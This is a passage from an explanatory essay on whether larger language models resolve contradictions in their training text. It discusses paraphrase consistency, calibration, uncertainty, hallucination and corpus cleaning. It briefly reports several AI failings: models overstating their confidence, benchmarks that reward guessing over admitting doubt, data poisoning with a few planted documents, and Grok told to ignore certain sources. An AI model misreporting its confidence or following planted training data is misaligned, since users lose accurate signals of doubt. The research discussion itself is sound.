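For base models, an increase of 2.88 in log-odds multiplies the odds of the true answer by about 18. Larger base models gave the true answer higher odds before the endorsement, but the endorsement also shifted their odds slightly more, although this varied a lot between questions. How often base models switched to the endorsed answer hardly changed with size. Larger instruction-tuned models switched clearly less often than small ones.

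On the same questions, instruction tuning reduced the share of reversed answers from 23.3% to 16.3%. The benefit was reliable only above about 7 billion parameters, and some smaller models became much easier to mislead. Most of the protection came from a larger starting margin. After De Marez and colleagues adjusted for how widely each model's margins varied, instruction-tuned models were not detectably harder to sway than base models.

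The larger margins in base models do not show that scale resolves contradictions, because the researchers kept only questions on which a model already favoured the true answer. This excluded any misconception that the model itself preferred. The training text is probably consistent on most of the remaining questions. Frequency matching predicts a growing margin on those questions, because a better-fitting model gets closer to the true answer's share of the text, which is near 100%.

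### Different wordings, same question

If larger models learn the true shares more accurately, their answers should vary less with the wording. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency...*, using 21,830 facts, each phrased in several ways. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it says that the painter Anne Redpath "passed away in" Edinburgh but that her "life ended in" London. They measured consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer.

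| Model | Parameters | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA | 30 billion | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Atlas, with retrieval | 0.33 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Atlas, with retrieval | 0.88 billion | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Atlas searches Wikipedia for relevant passages before it answers. Its smaller version was slightly more consistent than a LLaMA model with about 200 times as many parameters. Without the passages, its consistency fell to 0.60. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers hadn't adapted Atlas to work without retrieval. But BERT-large, a model of similar size that doesn't use retrieval, also scored 0.60.

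LLaMA gained only about one percentage point of consistency each time its size doubled. Part of the remaining inconsistency came from the test. Some of its automatically generated sentences were awkward, such as "died at Edinburgh", and it counted some compatible answers, such as Glasgow and Scotland, as different.

Newer models still change their answers when the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite questions and used two automatic checks to remove rewrites that changed the meaning. The tested models always chose the most likely token when answering. Human reviewers judged that 92% to 98% of about 1,250 question pairs asked the same thing. Depending on the model and the test, up to 47% of questions received mixed verdicts, for example correct for one wording and incorrect for another.

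Little of this variation shows up in average scores. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 received mixed verdicts across wordings on 31% of the questions. But when the researchers replaced each original answer with the most common verdict, its accuracy changed by only half a point, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The effect of size is harder to measure, because a weak model can look consistent by being wrong every time. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues recorded only whether an answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that names a different wrong person for each wording counts as consistent.

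Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on paraphrases of about 53,000 questions and found that scores dropped but rankings stayed fairly stable. On the original questions, four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as they would if they all always picked the same option. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent, but its answers would not depend on the questions.

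*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on comparisons such as the size of two cities. Bigger models generally answered more consistently across three similar wordings. Most models also did worse when asked for the smaller city than for the larger one, but this gap shrank with model size and was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

Two studies seem to be evidence against the idea that larger models are more consistent. One of them, *ConsistencyAI* (2025), found no reliable link between a model's size and how consistent its facts were for users from different demographic groups. The lightweight Qwen-Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4o, although the three most consistent models were Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5. However, the prompts described the user, and a model can treat that description as a cue, so the study didn't test paraphrasing alone.

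*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found larger shifts in probability across paraphrases in some bigger and instruction-tuned models. One of these, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, still ranked the possible answers more consistently than any other model tested. Its probabilities could change a lot without changing which answer ranked first.

### Why consistency can improve while the split remains

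A simple calculation shows why larger models could become more consistent without resolving the contradictions in their training text. Suppose that each wording shifts the log odds between two answers by a random amount, normally distributed around zero. The chance that two wordings produce different top answers depends on the size of these shifts and on how evenly the model divides its probability for a typical wording:

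| Probability of the more likely answer | Two wordings disagree, standard deviation 1 | Two wordings disagree, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 45% | 33% |
| 75% | 23% | 3% |
| 90% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If a larger model is less sensitive to irrelevant wording, its answers become much more stable on questions where the training text clearly favors one answer, but no more stable on questions where the text is evenly divided. A larger model can also improve by learning that the text is less divided than a smaller model's probabilities implied. Overall consistency would then rise with size, but the remaining inconsistency would be concentrated on questions where the text is actually divided.

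This suggests that scale makes answers less sensitive to paraphrases, makes them more sensitive to informative cues, and leaves the probability split under a neutral prompt. The studies that measured size trends most directly give the following picture:

| Study | Measure | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Hagström and colleagues | Agreement between wordings, LLaMA | 0.67 to 0.71 from 7 to 65 billion parameters |
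| Mukherjee and colleagues | Answer switches with the named country, no labels in training | 6.0% to 21.4% from 1 to 3 billion |
| De Marez and colleagues | Resistance to a false endorsement, base models | Slightly lower in larger models |
| De Marez and colleagues | Resistance to a false endorsement, instruction-tuned models | Higher in larger models |
| Li and colleagues | Preference for newspaper over social-media versions, Pythia | Higher in larger models |
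| Krestnikov | Share of the correct answer against a coherent false rule | 50.2% to 49.3% from 418 million to 3.08 billion |
| Krestnikov | Share of the correct answer against random errors | 56.8% to 56.6% from 418 million to 3.08 billion |

The evidence on paraphrases mostly supports the hypothesis, although the gains in LLaMA were small. The hypothesis would be wrong if large models changed their answers as often as small ones on questions where nearly all of the training text agrees. Researchers could test this by sorting questions by how divided the text is. If inconsistency fell just as fast on evenly divided questions, the cause would have to be something other than a better fit to the share of text supporting each answer.

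The evidence on cues is weaker, because Mukherjee and colleagues used different prompts at the two model sizes. The benefit of their training labels can be compared more fairly, since the prompts at each size were the same with and without labels. That benefit grew with size, as the hypothesis predicts, but only by about one percentage point.

Larger models also ignored the prompt more often in some of the prize-winning tasks that McKenzie and colleagues describe. These results are compatible if size helps a model use cues that predict what comes next in ordinary text. A country's name predicts which facts an article will mention, but a misspelling seldom predicts that the writer will repeat it.

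Post-training can then teach a model to follow instructions and resist a user's mistake, but it doesn't make large models immune to misleading context. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), one round of deceptive evidence raised GPT-5's average score for the hardest claims from 1.72 to 3.57, and three rounds raised it to 3.91. The hypothesis about cues would be wrong if larger base models responded less than smaller ones to cues that reliably identify a source, given the same training text and prompts.

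Krestnikov's results are the best evidence that the split remains, because he controlled how often each answer appeared, and neither of his shares in the table trended upward as the models grew sevenfold.

A model's accuracy can rise even when the share of probability it gives the correct answer barely changes. In his smaller models trained on equal amounts of truth and coherent error, accuracy on new problems rose from 20.8% at 3.5 million parameters to 35.5% at 86 million. The larger models were better at mathematics, but they still gave the correct answer slightly less than half of the probability. A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has begun to favor true answers over false ones.

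The newspaper result complicates this part of the hypothesis. Li and colleagues gave both versions of each biography equal space in the fine-tuning text, yet larger Pythia models ranked the newspaper version higher more often. Larger models may therefore be better at applying what they have learned about sources, even when the test prompt doesn't mention one. The rankings don't show how much probability moved. Still, if larger models recognise reliable writing more easily, their answers to some disputed questions could move towards the truth even if the proportions of the relevant text stay the same.

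A stronger test would be to train models of several sizes on one fixed corpus in which true statements support each other across subjects and a coherent falsehood conflicts with many of them. If the true answer's share of responses to neutral prompts rose steadily above its share of the text as the models grew, the claim that the split remains would be wrong, and so would Brette's claim about scale. Krestnikov's side experiment with answers checked across problems came closest to this test, but its gain in pair accuracy was smaller in the larger models.

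### Whether more true text dilutes a false claim

Adding parameters leaves the proportions alone, but adding text may not. Consider again the flat-Earth writers who produce 5% of the text about the shape of the Earth, and the phrase that they are 200 times likelier to use than other writers. Suppose that developers add more text by the other writers, who use the phrase at the same low rate as before:

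| Amount of text by other writers | Probability of "flat", neutral prompt | Probability of "flat", prompt with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 6% | 90% |
| Twice as much | 3% | 83% |
| Ten times as much | 2% | 51% |
| A hundred times as much | 1% | 10% |

On a neutral prompt, the false answer soon becomes rare, but its probability never falls below 1% because the other writers also say "flat" 1% of the time. When the prompt includes the phrase, the developers need about ten times as much training text before "round" is nearly as likely as "flat".

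Even this depends on the new text using the phrase. If the developers added only astronomy textbooks that never use it, the probability of "flat" after the phrase would stay at 90% however many they added. Flat-Earth writers would make up a smaller share of the corpus, but the phrase would become a more reliable sign of one, and the two effects would cancel. An article that quotes the phrase and explains why it is wrong would help more than another textbook, because it changes what follows the phrase in the training text.

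Krestnikov's experiments with unequal proportions support the prediction for neutral prompts. His models ranked the false answer above the correct one less often when a smaller share of the solutions followed the false rule. He varied the proportions within a fixed mathematical subject, so the correct text always addressed the same kind of problem as the false text. In a larger web corpus, the added text may not address the questions on which the existing text conflicts. It may include millions of pages about popular subjects and none about the year a minor duchy was created.

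New text can bring new errors, and a larger web crawl does not dilute flat-Earth pages if their proportion stays the same. A small number of documents may be enough to teach a model an association that rarely occurs elsewhere, since there is little competing text for that context. In 2025, researchers found that a nearly constant number of deliberately planted documents was enough to corrupt models of different sizes.

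## Whether the model is confident in both answers or in doubt

Brette thinks that if scaling leaves a model's probability divided between two answers, the division doesn't serve as a warning, because merging two confident statements gives a confident contradiction rather than doubt. Whether he is right depends on what "confident" means. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in at least three ways, and the results often disagree.

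Suppose that 60% of the texts that date an obscure battle put it in 1412 and 40% put it in 1421, and that every writer states the year without hedging. A base model that has learned these frequencies perfectly would give the following results:

| What researchers measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of each answer | 60% for 1412, 40% for 1421 |
| Tone of the sampled sentences | Certain every time |
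| Confidence the model states when asked | Whatever a writer would probably claim, perhaps 95% |

The model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, which is close to maximum uncertainty (0.97 bits of entropy out of a possible 1). But every sentence it produces sounds sure, because no writer in the corpus hedged. If asked how confident it is, the model answers by predicting more text. Someone who has just stated a date without hedging will probably claim to be sure of it, and nothing in the training objective ties that claim to the 60%.

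A user who reads one answer therefore sees no sign of doubt. Repeating the question may reveal the other date, but only if the program samples its answers.

In this idealised case, Brette is right about the tone and wrong about the probabilities. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, found a similar gap in real models. They trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language in use until the early twentieth century, without post-training. Its average perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability, was 31 for real historical events, 75 for invented ones, and 133 for real people credited with invented deeds.

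The model's writing did not reflect this difference. Phrases such as "it is not known" appeared at a rate of 3.5% in answers on unfamiliar topics and 8.3% on familiar ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they expressed doubt. Officials in the old texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, and the model had apparently learned this formula. Chen and colleagues call the comparison of rates suggestive because it comes from seven stages of a single training run, but hedging also did not track unfamiliarity in seven other models, in English and Japanese.

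These models were small, and an invented event is unfamiliar rather than disputed. Still, if models hedge where writers do, a base model's tone should depend on how people write about each dispute. Scholars who discuss Homer often mention that other scholars disagree, so a model would probably hedge about Homer but not about the shape of the Earth.

### Two reasons for a divided answer

A model may split its probability between two answers because it hasn't learned enough, or because the text itself varies. Researchers call uncertainty that more knowledge would remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain aleatoric. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin, for which no extra information improves on a prediction of 50% heads. Uncertainty about the year of a battle is epistemic for a historian, who might find a document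 that settles it, but for a model that predicts what writers say about the battle, their disagreement is much like a coin toss.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, put both kinds into one formula:

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

Here p\* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's. H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p\*‖p), is the extra loss the model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is the epistemic part, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. If p\* stands for the shares in the text, a model that gives 1412 a probability of 60% could be in any of these situations:

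| What the texts say | Uncertainty from the text (nats) | Uncertainty from missing knowledge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% say 1412, 40% say 1421 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All say 1412 | 0 | 0.51 |
| All say 1421 | 0 | 0.92 |

The model's output is identical in all three rows. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation from the output probabilities alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The difference matters because scaling can reduce only the values in the last column, unless it changes how much the writers disagree.

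A network might still contain information that its output doesn't show. To test this, Tomov and colleagues used questions with several right answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They estimated the true distribution by counting how often English Wikipedia connects each answer with the subject, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They then scored how well common uncertainty measures ranked questions by how far the model's distribution was from the estimated one, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

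Semantic entropy, one of these measures, groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they spread over the groups. Across six models it scored 0.73 to 0.91 on questions with one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.67 on questions with several. Probes of the network's activations scored 0.56 to 0.65 on the questions with several answers, so they detected little that the output didn't already show. A divided literature would pose the same problem for these measures, although Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the models' real training text, and heat and fuel are not rival claims.

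*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion, using a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model is confident where a smaller one is not, the smaller one presumably lacked knowledge. If both are unsure, the text probably varies. Simple probes on the smaller model predicted where the larger one would be more confident, even in a kind of text the probes had not been trained on.

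The two results may be compatible. Ahdritz and colleagues used ordinary running text, where in many cases it is probably easy to tell whether a model is uncertain because the text is unpredictable or because the model lacks knowledge. For example, any model is uncertain how the next sentence will begin, but only a model that doesn't know a famous name is uncertain how it ends. It is probably harder to tell whether a model is uncertain about a date because the date is disputed or because the model has only partly learned it.

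### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration only requires a model's probabilities to be right on average, so a calibrated model can still be wrong about every question on a particular topic. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its top answer on each of 1,000 questions, 100 of which concern popular myths. If it gets all 100 myth questions wrong but 800 of the other 900 right, it is still perfectly calibrated across the full set.

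OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found a related change in Llama 2, also from 2023. The base model was well calibrated on single phrasings of a question, and the chat version's answers depended more on the wording than the base model's did.

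More recently, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on a much larger set of models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated regardless of size, so scale improved their accuracy but not their calibration. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

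A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests that preference training harms calibration. The base version and a version further trained only to imitate example replies were better calibrated than a third, which developers had also trained to favour the preferred of two replies. Imitation training uses log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, but preference training does not. Step-by-step reasoning also harmed calibration. On school maths, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but many samples ended in a different one.

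Training a model to imitate example answers may also make it overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning led to overconfidence on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, whichever tuning data the developers used. The chat format could be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in that format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. If this holds for disputed claims, a model's confidence in a date would depend partly on who had just stated it.

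If post-training makes a model overconfident about the battle, the 60/40 split might become 95/5 without any new evidence about the year. The model would then give the same answer more often when asked repeatedly, and the user would be even less likely to notice the dispute. Overconfidence may have other causes too, since most of the small models that Betz and Richardson trained from scratch were also overconfident.

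All these tests compare probabilities with answers that are either right or wrong, so they can't show whether 60% was the correct figure for a particular question. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented worlds in which the correct probability is known exactly. For example, a memo might describe a submitted paper but omit some of the facts that determine whether it is accepted, so papers with identical memos can be accepted or rejected. For one memo, the exact chance of acceptance was 86%.

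Sixteen current models were shown 25 example memos with their outcomes and asked for the probability in a new case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact figures for peer review. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds, about company defaults and hidden messages between AI systems. The test measures how well a model estimates odds from evidence in its prompt, but not whether it would give sensible odds on a dispute that appeared only in its training data.

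### What models report when asked how sure they are

Most users can't see a model's probabilities, so they can only ask it how confident it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 openly available models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that rating with the probability the model had given the chosen option.

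On individual questions, the correlation between the rating and the probability averaged only 0.135, so the rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in the probability. Ratings were also an unreliable guide to accuracy. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for instruction-tuned ones. Ratings tended to follow probabilities more closely in larger base models, but not in larger tuned models. Adding approval or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities.

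The ratings are unreliable partly because they hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A rating that is almost always 10 can't distinguish a 60/40 split from near certainty. Hedging in ordinary prose can also be unreliable. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared the wording of answers with the models' internal confidence and found persistent mismatches across models and tasks.

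The network does seem to contain the missing information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy and steers its stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. So a model can contain a usable signal of doubt while reporting high confidence. For disputed questions, the signal would need to track disagreement as well as likely error, and this test did not separate the two.

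### Why a calibrated model must make errors

A model that knows its own odds can still produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that for some facts it has to. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Birthdays are a good example:

1. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the corpus concern a birthday that appears exactly once.
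2. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will then concern birthdays that the corpus doesn't contain.
3. A calibrated model reflects this, so about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be ones it has never seen.
4. It can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these will be false.

The model could avoid the errors by always writing "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and to other causes of error. They show that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. For unknown birthdays, it would classify little better than chance, so the misclassification rate is close to one half and nearly every birthday the model makes up is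 wrong.

Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, so they don't cover contradictions. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once. Repeating a rare birthday in more documents would therefore fix the errors they describe, but a widely repeated dispute would still cause errors. If 1412 is the right year for the battle, a model that matches a 60/40 split is wrong 40% of the time, however often the corpus mentions the battle.

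The proofs also do not show that every system must make errors. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never make up a fact, but it would not be calibrated to ordinary text.

### How grading discourages doubt

Developers could use post-training to teach models to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score an answer as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A developer who wants the top score therefore has a reason to train the model to guess.

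They propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the scores are:

| Stated threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
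|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

This would remove one reason to hide doubt, but it works poorly for disputed questions. An answer found in 60% of the text isn't therefore 60% likely to be right, and a myth that 95% of writers repeat would pass every threshold in the table. "I don't know" is also a poor reply when the corpus contains two well-documented positions. It would be better to say that most sources give 1412 and some give 1421, but the scheme has no separate score for that reply.

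### Tests on disputed facts

Very few studies have examined contradictions that models absorbed in training. In January 2026, Pham and colleagues knew of only two notable earlier ones. One of them, *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), took its disputes from Wikipedia's editing history. The researchers searched articles on controversial subjects for places where one editor had changed a word and the next edit had changed it back. After filtering out vandalism and synonyms, they had 694 questions with two competing answers.

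They put these questions to three chat models with 7 billion parameters each, along with questions about stable facts and facts that change over time. For each question they sampled ten answers and calculated the semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers differ more in meaning:

| Model | Stable facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
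| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Llama-2 and Mistral were more uncertain about disputed facts, but Qwen2 showed no difference, although others have cited the study as showing this uncertainty in models generally. The stable questions are also a poor baseline, because the models answered only 9% to 13% of them correctly. Their answers to those questions must have varied largely from ignorance, so the table compares disputed facts with facts the models mostly didn't know. The researchers suspected that the effects would be weaker in larger models but did not test any.

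In Pham and colleagues' work with invented biographies, the two answers were almost equally likely, which is cleaner evidence that contradictory text produces doubt, as measured by probability.

*The Future of Facts* comes closer to the confident contradiction that Brette describes. In that study, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, made-up facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease, then trained them further on the same sentences with the answers changed. The models answered open questions with the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they tended to confirm both.

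These models seemed sure of the new fact when they answered open questions, but they also accepted the old one when asked yes-or-no questions. Even confidence measured by probability can therefore depend on the form of the question. However, the models learned the two answers one after the other, and their training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. The results might differ with a corpus that mixes both answers from the start or includes corrections.

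None of these studies checked whether models tell users about the dispute. The best evidence comes from Guey and colleagues' study of inventors, where most answers treated the question of credit as open, but these are famous controversies that encyclopedias describe as disputed. When the prompt contained contradictory information, the 12 models in another 2026 study consistently asserted one answer. Instructions may help. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting documents, includes a prompt with instructions to attribute claims to their sources and acknowledge opposing views.

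Readers can't tell from a confidence score or a hedge what the disagreement is about. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a method that finds conflicting passages and steers the model to explain how they affect its uncertainty. Human raters found these explanations more helpful than ones produced without that step. However, the method needs the conflicting documents in the model's input. When the conflict comes from training, the input contains no conflicting passages to cite, and the model would have to reconstruct from memory who disagreed and why.

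## Whether cleaner text, later training or retrieval settles the conflict

Apart from scaling, developers mainly deal with a dispute in the training text by cleaning the text, training the model afterwards to prefer one answer, or giving it documents to consult when it answers. If any of these methods worked, it would count against Brette's claim that models will always be unreliable, but not against his claim about scaling alone.

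### Filtering the training text

Filtering changes the proportions of the text a model learns from. In the flat-Earth example, removing 90% of the text by flat-Earth writers has the same effect as collecting ten times as much text by everyone else, and removing 99% is equivalent to collecting a hundred times as much. Deleting a few pages is much easier than finding a hundred times as many good ones.

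This holds only if the filter can distinguish a flat-Earth page from an article that quotes one to refute it. Suppose the filter deletes 90% of the pages containing the phrase that flat-Earth writers favour, whoever wrote them. The remaining pages with the phrase would have the same mix of authors as before, so the probability of "flat" after it would still be 90%.

Ordinary content filters screen for harm, so they can miss false statements that are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) created datasets of training examples that asserted false versions of 12 facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2% when asked to judge harm. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

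Another method did respond to the falsehoods. It runs the text through a model and measures how far the model's activations move in directions associated with traits such as dishonesty. But the researchers had picked facts on which the model already strongly favoured the truth, so this kind of filter would probably work worst on questions where the training text is divided.

### What a retraction removes

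Retracted papers are relatively easy to filter out, because journals have already identified the errors. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and others that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and in 2010 it retracted the paper. A developer with a list of retractions could delete the paper from the corpus. But newspapers, campaigners and other researchers had repeated the claim for 12 years, in texts that carry no retraction notice. Deleting the paper's own notice could make things worse, because a model could learn from it that the paper was retracted.

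Retractions also cover only a small part of the inconsistency that Brette describes. Journals retract papers for misconduct or serious error, not because a better theory has appeared. A list of retractions would not include Proust's old figures for the oxides of copper, or most other results that later science replaced.

Retractions could still be a good way to test Brette's argument. Researchers could train models with and without the retraction notices, then ask about the retracted claims in a neutral prompt and in one that reads like the original abstract. If the notices led a model to reject the claims in both cases, it would have learned how the dispute ended from contradictory scientific text. If it still accepted them when the prompt resembled the abstract, Brette would be right about retractions, which are among the easiest cases in science.

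### Rewriting the corpus

Developers can also correct a false document instead of deleting it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), using Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

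The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three training runs each. The posts made up only 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Models trained on the false posts asserted that police had arrested people for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. With the false posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 of the 12 answers in each run.

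When the posts gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests, the models still claimed there had been arrests for arson. A program that checks figures one at a time could therefore leave a false story in place.

In June 2025, Elon Musk posted that his company xAI would use the next version of its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* reproduces the post.

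The plan is circular, because Grok would have to identify the errors using what it had learned from the uncorrected text. If it always kept the majority's answer, a 70/30 split in the old corpus would become 100/0 in the new one. A model trained on the new corpus would then stop contradicting itself on that question, whether or not the majority was right. The developer's preferences could also affect what counts as an error. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but said it was unauthorised.

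The most visible result so far is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Musk said Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly. EDMO reports that he asked xAI to have Grok do this for the top one million Wikipedia articles. Some Grokipedia pages, such as the one on buttocks, are nearly identical to Wikipedia's (Michigan Public, 2025).

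Other Grokipedia articles differ from Wikipedia on important points. ForkLog compared the two on climate change and found that Wikipedia described an almost unanimous scientific consensus that human activity is warming the planet, while Grokipedia cited critics who say such claims exaggerate the agreement. Both statements can be true, because Grokipedia attributed the objection to critics, but they would leave readers with very different impressions. A developer who collects training text from the web may now pick up both.

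Grokipedia has also had trouble correcting its errors. DiResta and Robertson found that the site had stopped deciding on suggested edits (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). Their sample of 225,496 suggestions showed no decisions after April 24, according to PCWPlus' *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott*. By October the site was accepting edits again, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). In November, Adair still found many errors (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026), though he thought the site showed that AI is good at finding obscure details.

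It is unclear whether xAI has trained any Grok model on rewritten text, so we can't tell from Grokipedia whether the second half of Musk's plan would work. The bushfire experiment is better evidence that correction can help, but the researchers had a police statement to correct the posts against, and nobody has an equivalent for the whole corpus. So cleaner text weakens the claim that models will always be unreliable, but only for questions that someone has already settled.

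### Choosing a speaker and rewarding the right answer

Post-training can change a model's answers without changing the corpus. It often begins with sample conversations between a user and a knowledgeable assistant. As the model learns to continue such conversations, the assistant becomes the most probable speaker and a flat-Earth writer an improbable one. Marks and colleagues describe this as selecting a persona. In the mixture formula, this selection changes the probability of each source but not what each source would say.

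Training on checkable answers directly changes the probability of the answer. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with an answer key, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more probable. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward equals p, the probability of the right answer, so it is highest when p is 1. Unlike log loss, this reward does not favor matching the frequencies of answers in the training text.

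Developers often subtract a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, partly to preserve its other abilities. If the penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, the best trade-off is

new odds of the right answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds by about 55:

| Question | Probability of the right answer before | After |
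|---|---|---|
| Shape of the Earth, neutral prompt | 94% | 99.9% |
| Shape of the Earth, after the flat-Earth phrase | 10% | 86% |
| A myth that nearly all of the text repeats | 1% | 36% |

The rejected answer becomes less likely but remains possible, and the prompt still affects which answer the model gives. For the myth, the wrong answer is still more likely, even though the key marks it as wrong. The table also applies only if training includes prompts like these, and few developers would think to include every phrase that flat-Earth writers favour.

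This method needs a way to check answers. Developers can check a sum or run a computer program, but nobody can supply a correct answer for who composed the *Iliad*. They would have to check the year of an obscure battle against one more document that somebody had chosen to trust.

Models can also represent what other speakers would accept. In the role-playing models that Sturgeon and colleagues studied, one direction in the activations separated falsehoods that a historical character would have believed from other falsehoods. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated true from false. A network can therefore represent a statement both as false and as something Darwin would have accepted.

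### Whether the rejected answer disappears

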